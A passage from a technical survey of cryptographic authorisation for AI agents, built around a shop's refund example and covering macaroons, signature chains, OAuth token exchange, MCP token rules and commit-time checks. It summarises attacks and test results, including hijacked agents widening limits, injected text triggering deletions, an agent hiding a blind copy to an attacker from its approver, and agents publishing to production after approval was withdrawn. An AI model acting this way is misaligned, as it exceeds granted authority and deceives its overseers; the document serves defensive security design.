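The request passed every check. The signature and the MAC correctly showed that the hospital agent had sent the request and that someone with the shared key had produced the evidence, respectively, but neither could show that the patient agent had approved 9,000 euros. The 14 rejections therefore apply only to attackers without the MAC key, and the result would be very different for a dishonest participant who has it.

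The insurance agent needed proof from the patient agent that would stay intact when it passed through the hospital. The patient agent already had an Ed25519 key. If it had used that key to sign the 120-euro limit and the insurance agent had verified the signature, the hospital agent couldn't have raised the limit. Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the originator's signature intact, among other remedies.

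The shop would create the same weakness if it gave its support agent the MAC key so that the agent could check an approval before passing it on. A customer who hijacked the agent's code could then rewrite the approval for any amount.

### Macaroons

Sometimes an agent that carries an authorisation should be able to narrow it but not change it in any other way. For example, the support agent may hand part of its task to a second agent with a lower limit. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that allows this without giving the agent the issuer's key. A macaroon contains an identifier and a list of restrictions, called caveats. The issuer computes a MAC for the identifier and then for each caveat in turn, using each result as the key for the next MAC.

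Suppose the gate and the executor share a secret key K, and the gate approves a refund of up to 80 euros on order 417. In simplified form, it calculates:

```
t0 = MAC(K,  "refund-8841")
t1 = MAC(t0, "action = refund")
t2 = MAC(t1, "order = 417")
t3 = MAC(t2, "amount <= 80.00 EUR")
```

The gate gives the support agent the four lines of text and the last tag, `t3`. The customer then agrees to keep the lamp in return for a partial refund, so the support agent passes the case to a second agent with a limit of 30 euros. It adds a line and uses `t3` as the key:

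```
t4 = MAC(t3, "amount <= 30.00 EUR")
```

The second agent receives all five lines and `t4`, but not `t3`. When it asks for a refund of 25 euros, the executor recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with `t4`, and then checks the refund against every line. This refund passes, but one of 80 euros would fail because it exceeds the 30-euro limit.

If the second agent deletes the line with the 30-euro limit, it needs `t3`, the tag for the remaining text. It can't compute `t3` from `t4`, because a MAC doesn't reveal its key. It can add the line `amount <= 8000.00 EUR` and compute a valid tag for it, but the earlier limits still apply.

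Only someone with the shared key K can still verify a macaroon, and anyone with K can also write any macaroon they like. Birgisson and colleagues give this as the main disadvantage compared with public-key credentials. However, the agents between the gate and the executor don't get K. If the patient agent had issued a macaroon with a limit of 120 euros, using a key it shared only with the insurance agent, the hospital agent could have lowered the limit but not raised it.

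### Restrictions that depend on another service

A macaroon can also require confirmation from a third party. Suppose the gate wants the fraud team's service to confirm, shortly before the payment, that it hasn't blocked customer-2291. This works as follows:

1. The gate picks a new secret key for this one check. It adds a line to the macaroon with two encrypted copies of the key, one for the fraud service and one that the executor can recover.
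2. The agent sends the fraud service its copy.
3. If the customer isn't blocked, the fraud service uses the key to create a second macaroon, called a discharge. It may be valid for only a few seconds.
4. The agent ties the discharge to the refund macaroon by hashing their tags together, so that a dishonest recipient can't use it with another macaroon. It then presents both.
5. The executor recovers the key and verifies the discharge.

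The executor doesn't have to contact the fraud service or share a permanent key with it. If the fraud team blocks the customer at 14:01, the agent can't get a new discharge at 14:03, and any earlier one soon expires.

Caveats protect the shop only if the executor understands them, a point that Surapani and colleagues make about delegation between agents. The executor should reject a macaroon if it can't interpret one of the caveats, because skipping that caveat would lift the restriction. It also has to combine repeated restrictions correctly. *Macaroons* (Madden, 2024) describes an integration with OAuth in which the earliest expiry time applies. If the latest applied, any holder could extend the permission by adding a caveat with a later time. Madden also lists the lack of a formal standard among the reasons not to use macaroons.

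Because caveats only remove permissions, an existing macaroon may permit more when the service gains new functions. If the gate had left out `action = refund` because the executor could only issue refunds, an old macaroon might also permit store credit once the shop added that feature. Birgisson and colleagues recommend that a service refuse new operations to existing macaroons by default, or that each macaroon name the version of the service it covers.

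### Chains of signatures

With public keys, the support agent can also narrow the permission, and anyone can check the result. Each message names the key that may use or pass on the authority:

```
gate signs:           order 417, up to 80.00 EUR, for key A
support agent signs:  order 417, up to 30.00 EUR, for key B
second agent signs:   refund 25.00 EUR on order 417
```

The support agent signs with the private key that matches A, and the second agent signs with the one that matches B. A verifier needs only the gate's public key to start, because each message contains the public key for checking the next. The dashboard could check the whole chain without being able to write any part of it. A thief who copied the chain would also need the second agent's private key to make a new request.

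Birgisson and colleagues outline a public-key version of macaroons in which the sender creates a new key pair for each recipient and hands over the private key. The sender could then keep a copy and sign in the recipient's name. The shop can avoid this by having each agent create its own pair and send only the public key. Signatures allow a wider choice of verifiers than MACs but take more computation.

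### Why an intact chain can still widen authority

If the support agent writes "up to 8,000.00 EUR" in its message and signs it, the chain still contains three valid signatures. The verifier can confirm who wrote each link and that nobody has altered it. It must also compare the limits to find out whether the authority became narrower.

In the one attack that Donno and colleagues' prototype accepted, the researchers added the permission `approve_reimbursement` to what the patient agent passed to the hospital agent. The verifier accepted the change because it checked the order of the agents and the final destination but didn't compare the permissions at successive steps. The researchers tested the path check by itself, so the result doesn't show that an outsider could have got the change past the MAC.

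Gallo (2026), in *Beyond Proof of Possession*, gives the condition in terms of sets. If C₀ is the set of actions that the original request allowed and Cᵢ is the set allowed after step *i*, then every step has to satisfy:

```
C(i+1) ⊆ C(i)
```

Each set must be a subset of the one before it, so an action absent from C₀ can't appear in any later set. For example, refunds of up to 30 euros on order 417 fall within refunds of up to 80 euros on the same order, but refunds of up to 8,000 euros don't.

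A verifier can enforce this by rejecting any chain in which a later message grants more than an earlier one, or by applying every limit at once, as a macaroon's verifier does. Either way, it must be able to interpret the permissions. It can easily compare two amounts in euros, but it needs a rule from the shop to decide whether "goodwill payment" is covered by "refund".

Limiting the amount in each message also doesn't limit the total refunded. The support agent could give three other agents permission to refund 80 euros each. Each permission is within the original one, but together they allow 240 euros. To prevent this, the executor can count all three agents' refunds towards the limit in the gate's original approval. Macaroons make this easier because every copy begins with the same identifier, here `refund-8841`.

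Gallo describes another case of Hardy's confused deputy, in which an agent holds several permissions at once. Suppose a manager has allowed the support agent to refund up to 500 euros on one case, and a customer's message on another case allows it only to look up an order. If the agent uses the manager's permission for the customer's case, it still presents a genuine token and proves possession of the right key. Gallo argues that the decision should depend on which request led to the action, as well as on what the agent holds. The paper proves that authority can't grow under this rule, but an implementation has to attribute every action to the right request and prevent actions that bypass the check. Both are difficult when one model reads messages from many customers.

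### Verifiers outside the shop

The payment service might want to check refund approvals itself. It serves thousands of shops and can't give them all the same MAC key, because any shop could then forge requests from the others. It can give each shop its own key, and a MAC made with that key is enough to identify the shop. But the shop needs a signature if it wants to prove to a court or a bank which refunds it requested, or if other outside companies have to check the same approval.

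In OAuth, an authorisation server can sign the tokens it issues, so other services can verify them with its public key. Donno and colleagues mention four standards that address parts of the delegation problem. They use these as reference points and don't implement them in full. The standards authenticate different things, so a service that relied on only one could still accept the wrong refund.

### Token exchange

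Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), describe how a program can trade one token for another that works at a different service. Suppose an employee, Mira, asks the support agent for the refund, and the agent passes the request to the executor. The executor can send Mira's token to the authorisation server and receive a new one for the payment service. The new token might contain these details:

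```
{"iss":"https://login.shop.example",
 "aud":"https://payments.example",
 "sub":"mira@shop.example",
 "scope":"refunds",
 "act":{"sub":"refund-executor",
        "act":{"sub":"support-agent"}}}
```

The `sub` field names Mira, for whom the executor is acting, and `act` names the executor. Jones and colleagues call this delegation. The server could also leave out `act`, and the payment service would then treat the executor as Mira, which they call impersonation.

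The nested `act` field shows that the support agent handled the request earlier. The authorisation server wrote the whole token and the support agent signed nothing, so the nesting is not a chain of signatures. Under the standard, services deciding whether to allow an action may consider only the current actor and the token's main fields, and must treat earlier actors as history.

The new token isn't closely linked to the old one. Extending Mira's original token doesn't change the executor's token, and if someone withdraws the original, the executor's token may still work unless the server has its own way of passing on the withdrawal. Jones and colleagues also warn that if a server doesn't authenticate the program requesting an exchange, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others.

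Two proposals from 2026 try to make the history more useful. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking the path across several exchanges. They define six formats, which differ partly in how much of the path they disclose. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, aims to describe the acting agent consistently across token types. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and neither is a standard.

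### Terms, keys and requests

The scope `refunds` in Mira's token doesn't include an order or an amount. Rich authorization requests (RFC 9396) let a program ask for precise terms, which the authorisation server can include in the token:

```
"authorization_details":[{"type":"refund","order":417,
  "amount":"80.00","currency":"EUR","payee":"customer-2291"}]
```

This standard describes what the token permits but doesn't authenticate that description, so the payment service still has to verify the token and compare its terms with the request. The shop and the payment service also have to agree on what a `refund` entry means. Surapani and colleagues consider the format the easier part, and see turning a task in ordinary language into terms that software can enforce as the unsolved problem.

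DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession", RFC 9449) ties a token to a key by including a hash of the executor's public key in the token. With each request, the executor signs a short statement containing the HTTP method, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The payment service can verify that the sender controls the right key, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. But the statement doesn't cover the body of the request, where the amount usually is. If a proxy changes the amount there from 80 to 8,000, the DPoP check still succeeds.

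HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421) can cover the amount. The sender signs chosen parts of a request, such as the method, the address and a header containing a hash of the body. The payment service has to require a signature over that header and check the hash against the body, because an attacker can change anything the signature doesn't cover. The signature authenticates only the sender, so if a hijacked executor signs a request for 8,000 euros, the signature is still valid.

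Using all four standards, the payment service would check the refund in this order:

1. It verifies that the shop's authorisation server issued the token for the payment service.
2. It reads whom the executor is acting for and checks that the executor may do so.
3. It verifies the DPoP statement, which shows that the sender controls the key tied to the token.
4. It verifies the signature on the request and the hash of its body.
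5. It compares the order, amount, currency and payee in the body with the terms in the token.

### Tokens for tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A program that offers tools is an MCP server. If the shop made its executor an MCP server, the agent could present an OAuth token when it called the refund tool, and the shop's developers might be tempted to have the executor forward that token to the payment service.

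In the July 2026 revision, the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token that wasn't issued for it. The server also must not pass a client's token to another service, and has to obtain a separate token for that service. If the payment service accepted tokens meant for the refund tool, any dishonest server that received one could use it to move money. The payment service also couldn't tell whether a request had come from the agent or the executor.

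Not everyone follows the rule. Apollo GraphQL acknowledges in *Limitations* that its MCP server sends clients' tokens straight to the services behind it. It explains that many businesses need to know the original user to apply their existing access controls and keep different customers' data apart. Token exchange can meet this need, since a new token can still name Mira, but the business would need an authorisation server that supports the exchange and services that accept the new tokens.

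WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, writes that many developers still don't check whom a token is for. Authorisation is also optional in MCP, so a server might not require a token.

MCP permissions can grow during a task. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, the July revision clarifies that a client should keep its earlier permissions when it requests additional ones. This keeps a long-running agent from losing access partway through. It also means an agent that first read orders and later needed to make refunds may end up with a token for both. If it then gives part of the work to another agent, it should pass on a narrower token rather than its own.

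### Authorisations that the user signs

In most of the designs so far, a company's gate or authorisation server issues the approval, and anyone who relies on it has to trust that company to represent the user's wishes. If the user signs the approval, the company can't forge one without the user's key.

Payment mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy, apply this idea to purchases. In the first version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, the seller signs a cart with its contents and price, and the customer then signs to approve it. A customer who won't be present for the purchase can sign a statement of intent in advance, with limits such as a maximum price. The seller, a payment company and the customer's bank may all need to check the approval. If they all shared a MAC key to do so, any of them could make up a purchase in the customer's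 name.

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes user signatures for agents' actions in general. Like the two OAuth proposals, it is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard. It expires in December 2026. Nelson works for Authproof, which offers a hosted version of the protocol.

Suppose the shop rents its support agent from another company, which the draft calls the operator. The shop's manager is the user, and authorises the agent in four steps:

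1. The operator shows the manager its instructions to the agent, along with the permitted actions, any prohibitions and the period of validity.
2. The manager reviews these and signs them, for example with a key stored in a phone or security device. The signed record is called a delegation receipt.
3. The receipt goes into an append-only log, which accepts new entries but reveals changes to old ones. This happens before the agent starts, and the log supplies the official time.
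4. The agent verifies the receipt before every action.

The receipt contains a hash of the operator's instructions. If the operator later claims that the manager approved different instructions, anyone with both texts can compare their hashes with the one in the receipt. Nelson claims that the public log is enough to prove any deviation from the approved instructions. This seems too strong, because the log records what the operator promised, but an investigator also needs reliable evidence of what the operator gave the agent.

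The receipt also includes the user's public key. The verifier needs separate evidence that this key belongs to the manager. Otherwise, the operator could sign in the manager's place with its own key pair.

When one agent passes work to another, the draft requires a second receipt that names the first. The verifier must check that the second receipt grants no permissions beyond those in the first, the comparison missing from Donno and colleagues' prototype. The delegating agent signs the identifiers of both receipts. Each identifier is a hash of its receipt's contents, so the signature also protects the permissions.

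The draft's required format describes a permitted action by an operation and a resource, such as `refund` and `order/417`, with no separate field for an amount. The shop could write its 80-euro limit into the resource name, a prohibition or one of the optional fields. The receipt's signature would protect the limit in any of these places, but a verifier that couldn't interpret the limit wouldn't enforce it.

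## Whether a valid signature shows that the approved action is the one executed

A valid signature on a refund approval shows that the gate issued the approval and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the executor makes the refund the gate approved. One objection to signing is therefore that preventing forgery solves a minor problem if approvals fail mainly because products apply genuine ones to the wrong action.

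### Seventeen genuine approvals

The 17 security advisories in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* are the best evidence for the objection. Thirteen concern OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Cursor and Claude Code, which are both coding agents, account for two each. The first three rows of this selection come from the five cases in which an approval outlived a change, and the rest from the 12 in which it had never covered the action:

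| What the user had approved | What the product ran | What the fix checks |
|---|---|---|
| A script | The script after someone had rewritten it | The script still matches a snapshot from the time of approval |
| A command | A different program, after a change to PATH, the list of folders that the computer searches for programs | The command's name still leads to the approved program |
| A queued action | The same action, after the policy had become stricter | The current policy still allows the action |
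| One exact command | The same program with other arguments | The stored approval includes the arguments |
| A command in one directory | The same command in another directory | The stored approval includes the directory |
| A file transfer | A transfer on another machine | The stored approval includes the machine |
| A plug-in at a fixed version | Whatever code was on a branch with the same name | The code's hash equals the approved one |

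If these products had signed exactly what they recorded, the signatures would have verified and the wrong actions would still have run. Santos-Grueiro's classification of the fixes suggests what the products lacked: seven fixes record or display more of the action at approval, six compare more of the actual request with the approval, three check an outside fact, such as a script's contents, and one reapplies the current policy. As the paper describes them, none of the fixes adds a signature.

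The survey shows that some real failures would still happen even if forgery were prevented. It doesn't measure how common forgery is, because it leaves out forged and self-granted approvals.

Kodathala and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they audited ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent and its tools. They could measure how firmly an approval was tied to an action in eight of them. In four of those, a hook (code that runs automatically at a certain point) or a stored history, for example, could still change the action after approval. From reading the programming interfaces, they judged that none of the ten produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. A shop that builds on one of these runtimes may therefore have to add both the signature and the comparison.

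### Adding a token to recorded runs

In *Approval Laundering* (2026), Yang Wang (not the Wang who designed ZeroGate) tested what a cryptographic token would have fixed. Wang gave Claude Code ordinary tasks, with no attacker, in environments built to expose gaps between an approval and its effect.

In one environment, the user has approved `git commit -m "wip"`, a command that saves changes to a code repository. The repository has a hook that adds every changed file before each commit. In 9 of 20 runs, the agent ran exactly the approved command, but the commit included an edit to a scratch file that the user hadn't meant to save.

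Wang then designed a token with a keyed tag, in effect a MAC, over the user, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry. Replaying 118 recorded runs showed which failures the token would have stopped:

| Failure | Effect of the token |
|---|---|
| A different agent used the approval | Stopped every case |
| A different session used the approval | Stopped every case of the one kind tested |
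| The approved command had an extra effect, as with the hook | Changed the outcome of 1 run in 20, which is not statistically significant |
| A command fitted an allowed pattern but reached a file that the pattern didn't mention | No effect |

The token helped when one of its fields differed from what the user had approved, but not when every field matched and the command still did something the user hadn't approved.

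The study is an unsubmitted working draft about one product. Wang also decided in advance what each approval permitted, without asking users what they had understood. The rates are therefore weak evidence about ordinary use, but the reason for the token's limits applies to any check that compares recorded fields.

The shop would face the same limit if the payment service were set to add a 10-euro voucher to every refund. The executor would send exactly the request that the gate had approved, so comparing the two would not reveal the voucher. Someone who knows about the voucher has to include it in the action that the gate approves, or turn the voucher off.

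### What belongs under the signature

Five fields are enough to describe the refund that the gate signs. A command on a computer needs a longer list:

- the target, including the machine on which the command will run
- every argument
- the content of any script or file that the command uses, as a hash
- the working directory, because `delete reports` removes a different folder depending on where it runs
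- the environment, meaning settings such as PATH that can change which program a name starts

As with the refund, the verifier has to rebuild all of this from the final request, and then use exactly what it compared. If it checks a script's hash and then reopens the file to run it, someone can replace the file in between. The gate and the executor can also parse the same bytes as two different calls, so *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) recommends parsing each call once and passing that parsed call to the executor, sealed with its identifier if it crosses a network.

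*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* describes a small test of how much a signature's coverage matters, using three services that Santos-Grueiro built to accept signed approvals. In the original version, each approval named only a counter that showed whether it was current, so an approval with a genuine signature for one action could authorise another. Santos-Grueiro then changed about 30 lines of code so that the signature covered the whole action. The services then rejected all six mismatched sets of evidence, including four that had the right target and operation. If the shop's executor compared only the operation and the order number, it would likewise accept an approval for a different amount on order 417.

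Broad approvals let an attacker do more. With Leong's folder-wide token, attacker-supplied text triggered deletions in 31 of 42 trials. But an approval can also depend on too much. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the services refused all nine harmless cases when approvals depended on a counter for the whole service, and accepted all nine when approvals depended only on facts about the action itself. Similarly, the shop shouldn't tie approval of a refund to the entire order record, because correcting a delivery note would cancel the approval.

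A signature also can't correct a mistake by trusted software. Xu and colleagues deliberately put false read-only labels on tools that change things, and unsafe calls got through in 9,302 of 9,584 test cases. Authentication showed only that nobody had tampered with the labels, not whether they were correct.

### What the approver saw

If a manager approves the refund, what the manager's device signs can also differ from what the manager reads. Kodathala and colleagues base their design on passkeys, which are signing keys stored on a phone or similar device. A passkey signs the data it receives but doesn't display it, so the manager has to trust the approval page. If the agent writes that page, it can describe an 80-euro refund to the customer while the device signs a refund to someone else.

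In one of their tests, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent adds a blind copy to an attacker's address. The researchers showed the request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when the agent wrote the description and left out the blind copy, but all 15 refused when trusted software generated the description from the actual call.

With the trusted description, the models caught 98% of the attacks in this part of the study, up from 30% without it. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the results don't show how often a manager would notice an attack.

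### Commit-time authorisation

A refund may depend on facts held by several services. One service records whether an approval is still in force, another records the current state of the order, and a third records whether the warehouse has received the broken lamp. Each can sign a true statement, but the executor still has to check whether the statements together permit the refund.

Commit-time authorisation, the rule that Santos-Grueiro proposes, requires at least one complete and current justification at the moment an action takes effect. For the refund, a justification could have five parts:

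- an approval that covers this exact refund and that nobody has withdrawn
- up-to-date facts on which the approval depends, such as the version of the order
- finished prerequisites, such as the lamp's return
- a match between the request and the approved refund
- a permitted route, such as a support task that nobody has cancelled

A design called CommitGate enforces the rule in four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action and may name the justifications it wants to use. It can't write or alter the evidence.
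2. A trusted adapter collects signed claims from the services that know each fact.
3. CommitGate verifies the signatures and looks for one complete justification.
4. The service that makes the change checks the authority again, in the same indivisible operation as the change itself.

The last step is necessary because a fact can change after CommitGate's check. Santos-Grueiro ran 12 unauthorised cases against each of several designs. A design that only rechecked the resource before writing let nine through. In three of these, authority had lapsed between the check and the write, and in another three a claim was forged. CommitGate with a final check in the service let none through. A service that performed all the checks itself also let none through, so the protection came from the checks, not from running them in a separate program. One of those checks was verifying signatures, which exposed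 the forged claims.

A further test used agents that fixed bugs and then published their code. After each agent had read its approval, the researcher silently withdrew it. When the publishing service checked only that the repository was in the expected state, three commercial models published to production without authority in all 12 runs. When the service also checked the approval, none published to production, and in 11 of 12 runs the agent published to a test area instead, as its instructions allowed and a separate approval permitted.

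### How genuine claims can add up to a false approval

If an executor checks each part of the evidence separately, it can accept a combination that nobody approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* calls this evidence pooling and illustrates it with a support ticket. The same thing could happen with order 417:

1. The order record is at version 7. A manager gives approval 3 for the refund.
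2. The warehouse records that it has sent a replacement lamp, so the order moves to version 8.
3. A manager sees the new record and gives approval 4, then withdraws it. Nobody remembers to withdraw approval 3.

| | Order version when given | Still in force? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | 7 | Yes |
| Approval 4 | 8 | No |

A poorly designed executor checks for an approval that is still in force and finds approval 3. It then checks for a signed claim that names the current version of the order and finds the one issued with approval 4. Both claims are authentic and current, so it pays the refund. But no approval in force covers the refund at version 8, and the customer receives both a replacement and 80 euros.

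The error lies in the order of two conditions:

```
unsafe:  for every requirement, some justification meets it
safe:    some justification meets every requirement
```

The remedy is to give each justification (a "candidate" in the paper) a unique identifier and include it in every signed claim. The executor accepts a set of claims only if they all carry the same identifier. Here, the claims about approval 3 and version 8 carry different identifiers, so the executor refuses. Approval 3's own claims fail because they refer to version 7, and approval 4's fail because a manager withdrew that approval. If approval 4 were still in force, its complete set of claims would be enough, whatever had happened to approval 3.

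Santos-Grueiro used a proof-checking program to prove that, in a formal model, every accepted candidate contains an approval that is in force and that someone gave at the current version. The proof assumes that issuers never reuse an identifier and always record the version at which the approval was given. If a service attached a version 8 claim to approval 3's identifier, every signature would still verify, and the executor would accept a refund that nobody had approved in those circumstances.

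In a test with LangChain, the adapter rejected pooled claims. When the comparison of identifiers was removed, the pooled claims led to an unauthorised change. However, pooling appeared only in cases built to test it and in none of the 17 advisories. A shop with one gate can avoid pooling more simply by putting the order version in the same signed record as the approval, which leaves no separate claims to mix.

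Agents can make a related mistake when they gather evidence for an action. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up one charge on a customer's account and then refunds another. Even if the amounts match, evidence about the first charge doesn't show that the second is a duplicate or qualifies for a refund.

### Accepting an approval only once

The executor has to check and record a nonce in one step, just as the gate has to look up an opaque reference and mark it as used. A database can ensure this by allowing each nonce to appear only once. If two copies of the executor try to add `9f3a61c4` at the same moment, one succeeds and the other must refuse to pay.

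In ZeroGate, Wang uses one database transaction to mark the nonce as used, update any limit on total use, and save a receipt. When eight processes presented the same pass at once, the database admitted one. When eight processes presented different passes that shared a limit of three uses, it admitted three. Wang ran each test once, so the results illustrate the mechanism but don't measure its reliability.

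The guarantee covers only one database. If the shop runs executors in Frankfurt and Dublin with separate nonce stores, each can accept a copy of the same validly signed record, and the customer receives 160 euros. To prevent this, the shop can use one shared store for both regions, assign each order to a single region, or name one region's executor in the signed record so that the other refuses it.

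A used nonce doesn't mean that the payment happened, either, because the executor may crash after recording the nonce and before calling the payment service. Wang tested this by killing a process at the equivalent point in an upload. The pass was marked as used, nothing had reached storage, and trying the pass again failed. The test program had to recover the saved request and resend it. The shop needs a similar recovery procedure, or a customer with a genuine approval may never receive the money.

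### A new token for a spent authorisation

Recording nonces doesn't help if the gate issues a second record for the same refund. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay, and measured how often agents create the opportunity for it. Their simulated runs used 282 high-risk actions and left the outcome uncertain in one of four ways. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 of the 10,152 runs, or 39.8%:

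| What made the outcome uncertain | Runs with an equivalent repeat |
|---|---|
| The confirmation of success got lost | 58% |
| The call timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| The agent delegated the task or restarted | 24% |

An issuer that remembered only used tokens rejected every old token but issued a new one for every repeated request.

CapLease, the researchers' design, counts uses of the user's decision instead. Each entry in its database combines the exact action, the confirmation that allowed it, and the number of permitted uses. For the shop, it would work like this:

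1. **Issue.** The gate looks for an entry with this refund and this confirmation. If it finds one, it returns the existing entry instead of creating a new one.
2. **Prepare.** Before paying, the executor reserves the single permitted use. Only one executor can do this, and the reservation comes with a fixed payment identifier.
3. **Commit.** After the payment service confirms the refund with the same identifier, the executor marks the use as complete.

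If the confirmation is lost, the executor resumes the existing reservation and sends the same identifier. The payment service must recognise the identifier and return the earlier result without paying again. If it doesn't, CapLease can still limit how often the executor may start a payment, but not how often money moves. If a second lamp from the same order arrives broken, the gate needs a new confirmation for the new refund.

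The researchers compared CapLease with other controls on 282 workflows. SUDP, a design that ties a single-use permission to an exact operation, blocked every attempt to reuse a permission. But in every workflow, it allowed a new permission for the same user decision. CapLease blocked both the reuse and the new permission.

Another design, Server Ledger, did exactly as well as CapLease. It keeps the same database entries but sends the executor only a reference to them, while CapLease sends an authenticated copy of the terms. Xu and colleagues conclude that the lasting record prevents replay, whichever form the token takes. The gate would therefore still need to keep this database even if the refund record were signed.

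The gate must also recognise a repeated request when the agent words it differently. In a test with 324 pairs of equivalent calls, rules written for each tool reduced the share of pairs not recognised as equivalent from 13.9% to 0.9%. The rules wrongly matched none of another 324 pairs, in which the two actions had different effects.

### Withdrawal before expiry

Wang points out that an executor without a connection can't tell whether the fraud team has withdrawn a signed approval. It can either refuse to act until it reconnects or act on information that may be out of date.

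The window is shorter if the executor needs a fresh permit just before it acts. In CommitGate's design for separate services, the approval service checks that the approval is still in force and issues a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action, which the paper calls a reservation. The service making the change uses up the permit in the same operation. After a withdrawal, the approval service issues no more permits, but an existing one keeps working until it expires.

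The two services' clocks may also disagree. Suppose a permit lasts 30 seconds and each clock may be wrong by half a second. If the approval service's clock is half a second fast, the expiry time it writes is really 30.5 seconds away. If the other service's clock is half a second slow, it reaches that time another half-second late:

```
latest use = issue time + lifetime + 2 × clock error
           = issue time + 30 s     + 2 × 0.5 s
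           = issue time + 31 s
```

If the shop's executor received such a permit at 14:00:50 and the fraud team withdrew the approval at 14:01:00, the executor could still use the permit until 14:01:21. Without the permit, the executor might accept the original approval until 14:05. The shop also has to allow for the time the payment request takes, because the outside payment service can't move the money in the same transaction that uses up the permit.

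Santos-Grueiro tested withdrawal during a permit's lifetime only with a simulated clock. A permit issued at tick 10 was due to expire at tick 12 and was withdrawn at tick 11. The service still accepted it until tick 12 and refused it at tick 13, as the design intends.

A shorter lifetime reduces the risk, but more permits expire before the executor can use them. In one heavily loaded test, almost all permits with a 100-millisecond lifetime expired this way. The alternative is to check for withdrawal both when the permit is issued and when it is used. CONTINUITY, another design from 2026, does this, and in Santos-Grueiro's comparison it refused a withdrawn permit that CommitGate would have accepted. But the executor then depends on a lookup again, even though the permit has a valid signature, because it needs current information about withdrawals at the moment of payment.

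## Whether signing only moves the trust to the key

Anyone who can use the gate's private key can approve a refund of 8,000 euros to themselves, and the executor will accept the signature as valid. A critic can therefore object that signing only moves the trust to the key. Signing means the shop has to protect the key instead of every place where someone could write a record, but the shop gains very little if the agent's own process can read that key.

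The objection that signing only moves the trust to the key is right when the key is badly placed. It is weaker otherwise, because one key on one machine is usually easier to protect than every queue, database and model context that a record passes through. How much easier depends on where the key is stored.

### Where the shop keeps the key

The shop could leave the key in the agent's process, move it to a separate gate process with its own user account, or put it in a hardware security module or an enclave. A hardware security module is a device that stores keys and signs data on request without revealing the keys. An enclave is a part of a computer's memory, or a whole virtual machine, that the processor shields even from the operating system or host outside it.

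The table covers the case where the executor runs on another machine and holds the payment credential there, so an attacker needs an approval to get money.

| Where the key is | An attacker who controls the agent's process | An attacker who controls the gate's operating system |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's process, with the gate | Can sign any refund and copy the key | Can do the same |
| In a separate gate process | Can only propose refunds, which the gate checks | Can sign any refund and copy the key |
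| In a hardware module that only the gate can call | Can only propose refunds | Can sign any refund while the access lasts, but can't copy the key |
| In an enclave that also runs the gate's rules | Can only propose refunds | Can't copy the key or change the rules, but may be able to feed the gate false order data |

Most of the benefit comes from moving the key into a separate process (the second row). Someone who hijacks the agent then has to get an 8,000-euro refund to a customer who paid only 80 euros past the gate's rules. The hardware matters if the attacker gets further than the agent.

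A protected key can still be used to sign the wrong refund. A hardware module signs the bytes it receives and cannot check them against the order database, because it has no access to it. If the shop lets the agent's account call the module, a hijacked agent can have its own records signed without seeing the key.

An attacker with ten minutes' access to the module can also sign approvals to use later. For example, they could sign a record that expires next Friday at 14:05. Even if the executor rejects any record with more than five minutes left before it expires, it will accept this one on Friday from 14:00 until 14:05. The shop therefore has to replace the key after such an intrusion, even though nobody copied it.

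### Microsoft's proposed enclave keystore

Microsoft's *ADR 0010* (2026), a design document for its Agent Governance Toolkit, proposes using enclaves to protect the keys that agents use to identify themselves. Microsoft warns that if such a key is in a file or an environment variable, an attacker who compromises the host gets a fully valid agent identity and can use it from an unapproved environment.

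The first version would run on Microsoft's Azure cloud:

1. The agent runs in a virtual machine that an AMD processor protects from the host.
2. The processor produces a signed report about the virtual machine, a step called attestation.
3. An Azure service checks the report against expected values.
4. If the report passes, Azure's key store releases the agent's private key into the virtual machine.

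The attestation evidence includes a hash of the agent's identity, the current challenge, a nonce and the public key. This stops an attacker from reusing the evidence for another agent, session or key.

The design distinguishes keys that the key store released, keys that the enclave generated itself and ordinary local keys. A policy could require one of the first two for refunds and accept a local key for looking up orders. If a policy requires the enclave and attestation fails, the software must stop, because silently falling back to a local key would remove the protection.

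The enclave protects the key from the host machine, but not from software inside the enclave. If the shop ran the agent and the gate in the same protected virtual machine, a hijacked agent might reach the key. A bug that exposed the gate's memory could also leak the key, and the earlier attestation would still match the stolen key. The gate should therefore have its own protected virtual machine, with as little other software as possible.

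### Creating a key and telling verifiers about it

The shop should create the key pair where the gate will use it, so the private key never has to be moved. The toolkit uses Ed25519 keys for agents' identities. Microsoft's *ADR 0001* (2026) explains that these keys keep identity data compact and make signing fast enough for frequent key changes. However, organisations whose systems support only RSA, an older scheme, need an adapter.

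Next, the executor needs the public key and a rule about its use. The entry in its settings might look like this:

```
issuer:       refund-gate
key:          gate-key-7
algorithm:    Ed25519
public key:   (32 bytes)
may approve:  refund, up to 100.00 EUR
```

The last line limits the damage if someone steals the private key. The thief could approve many refunds of up to 100 euros, but couldn't approve a refund of 8,000 euros. The public key isn't secret, but the shop has to guard the entry against changes.

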